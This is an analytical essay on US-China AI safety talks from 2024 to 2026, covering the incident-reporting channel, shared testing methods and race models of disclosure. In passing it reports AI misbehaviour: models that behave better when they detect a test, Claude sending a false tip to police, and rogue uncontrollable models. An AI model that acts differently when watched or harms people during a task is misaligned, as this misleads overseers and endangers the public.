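American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady its overall relationship with the United States. Sheehan's method would have worked badly there because American engineers couldn't have learned much about Chinese testing by questioning diplomats.

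Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new government talks on AI. Expectations were low. The consultant Paul Triolo thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

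Days later, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They promised another exchange by November. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

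About a week after the summit, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. His reported rejection did not cancel the agreement. Two countries can warn each other about accidents and compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities without accepting common limits, and safety in parallel does not depend on them.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the next meeting, in Shenzhen, to cover methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That is close to what Sheehan proposed. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

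Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent announced one agreement, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends the Lima understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it gives neither side any information about the other's testing.

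There appears to be no public account of a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, or of any exchange of test methods. Officials may have held a session privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it is harder to keep safety separate from chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China Daily, a state newspaper, had just complained in an editorial that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

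### Why talk is cheap

A statement carries little information if a careless government would make it as readily as a careful one. In the invented example from the race models, A should hurry if it thinks there is more than about a 38% chance that B is hasty. Suppose A puts the chance at 50%, and B then announces that its laboratories test thoroughly. A hasty B would say the same, so A's estimate stays at 50% and it still hurries.

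Now suppose that a careful B would publish detailed test results 60% of the time and a hasty B only 20% of the time. If B publishes results, A should lower its estimate that B is hasty to 25%, and A then does better by being careful. If B publishes nothing, A should raise that estimate to 67%. Not publishing counts against a developer only where careful developers usually publish. Until autumn 2026 hardly any Chinese developers did, so the lack of published results was little evidence of how careful they were.

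Some kinds of evidence are harder to fake than others, and most of them also reveal something about capability.

| Evidence | About care | About capability | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Which dangers the developer looked for and how well its safeguards held | How good the model is at hacking or biology | The developer chooses what to publish, and some models behave better when they detect a test |
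| Shared test methods | How well the testers understand a danger | Which abilities they have seen or expect | Laboratories may not use the methods their government shares |
| Outside evaluators | Whether the developer follows its own rules | A great deal, if they can see unreleased models | A rival may distrust evaluators whom the developer chose |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and how quickly staff noticed | What the system managed to do | Open developers look worse than secretive ones |
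| Costly restraint | What the developer will give up for safety | Possibly that it has a lead to spare | Sceptics may see a commercial motive |

Outside evaluations offer the strongest evidence of care, because a careless developer has the most to lose by allowing them, but they are also the hardest evidence to use across a border. American laboratories are unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator watch them train a model, and Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American evaluator. Shared methods could partly solve this problem, because if evaluators in both countries ran the same tests, each government would at least know what the other's results meant.

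Restraint does not always persuade a rival, even when it requires sacrifice. Anthropic delayed a training run at the end of November, and two days later a senior adviser to the Chinese government still said publicly that development came first.

### What Beijing has asked to see

In September Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether America regulates its most advanced models enough. Of all the reports, this one comes closest to showing that people inside the Chinese government believe America is careless about AI safety. These officials were preparing for talks, and there is no sign that they wanted looser rules at home in response.

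*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, suggests that Beijing has a selfish reason to find out what American laboratories are doing. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten Communist Party rule. The Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from an American laboratory more than one from its own companies, because American laboratories are under intense pressure from competitors and investors.

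In a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for specific evidence. It argued that before asking China to restrict its models, Washington should investigate its own companies, have third parties audit them and publish the rules they follow. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models.

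The Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028, and the Trump administration has not published the criteria it uses to review new models before release. A Chinese official therefore can't tell what an American model has to pass. Publishing at least the general criteria would have little downside for Washington, and would help Americans judge the reviews too.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, recommends honestly showing China what Americans have observed and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. That briefing would be more believable than a list of American safeguards because it would disclose an American failure.

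The think tank also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and on controlling models. It thinks America might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese companies could build the methods into the open-weight models that people everywhere download. But a laboratory that already expects to borrow American solutions would then have even less reason to develop its own.

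### When information hurts

Accurate information can make a race more dangerous if it replaces misplaced trust. Suppose A, in the invented example, thinks there is only a 20% chance that B is hasty, so A is careful. If A then finds out for certain how B behaves, it will stay careful if B is careful and start hurrying if B is hasty. Assuming B doesn't change its behaviour, the average chance of disaster rises from 8.5% to 10%.

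If A starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its rival is careless, it is already hurrying. Learning the truth then lowers the average chance of disaster from about 26% to 17.5%, because half the time A finds out that it doesn't need to hurry. So disclosure helps most when fear is already high. In both cases A is slightly better off, by its own measure, knowing the truth, so a government won't choose to stay ignorant for the sake of everyone's safety.

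Better information could well confirm American officials' worries, since the leading Chinese laboratories probably do lag behind the best American ones on frontier safety. But a government that learns of a specific weakness can respond without rushing its own AI development. If it knows that a Chinese model's safeguards are easy to remove, it can warn hospitals and power companies and help them repair their software. The simple example leaves out such responses.

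A single disclosure can also ease one fear and raise another. Moonshot's published scores showed how much hacking ability it had given up in K3.1 Pro. That sacrifice would reassure someone worried about Chinese carelessness, but someone worried about China's position would notice that Moonshot could have built a better hacking model.

The incident channel has this problem too. Sending an alert means admitting a failure and may reveal what an unreleased system can do, so a government that expects its rival to exploit the news has a reason to wait. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Neither government can safely assume that every alert is true, since American agencies sent misleading messages through a double agent during the Cold War.

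### Which beliefs can information correct?

The belief that a rival is careless about safety is the easiest to correct because it concerns current practices in laboratories that evaluators could visit. An official who thinks Chinese developers do no frontier testing is wrong, and a few well-documented evaluations could show this. But correcting the belief would change policy only if the official's choices depended on it, and most American opponents of AI rules have given other reasons for opposing them.

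There is already plenty of information about who is ahead. Anyone can download and test the best Chinese open models, and publicizing the results more widely might correct the belief, held by many Americans, that China leads. But officials who know the figures still disagree about what to do. After Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported, Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Evidence that the gap was narrowing would probably make him want to move faster. During the Cold War, the United States kept building missiles even after satellite photographs corrected the belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles.

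In the race models, knowing more about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous when each side chooses only once, but it can make the race safer when the sides can see each other speed up and respond.

The reciprocity belief is the hardest to correct with documents, because it concerns what the rival would do in a situation that has not yet arisen. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese test report could not refute that prediction. The Center for American Progress points out that his remark leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change his mind. Neither government appears to have made the other a specific public offer to slow down together, so both are guessing how the other would respond.

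Smaller exchanges would give them some evidence. Washington could publish the criteria for its model reviews and ask Beijing to publish its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Either side could send an alert about a minor incident and see how quickly the other replied. A country that cooperated in both exchanges might still refuse to slow down, since a slowdown would require a far larger sacrifice.
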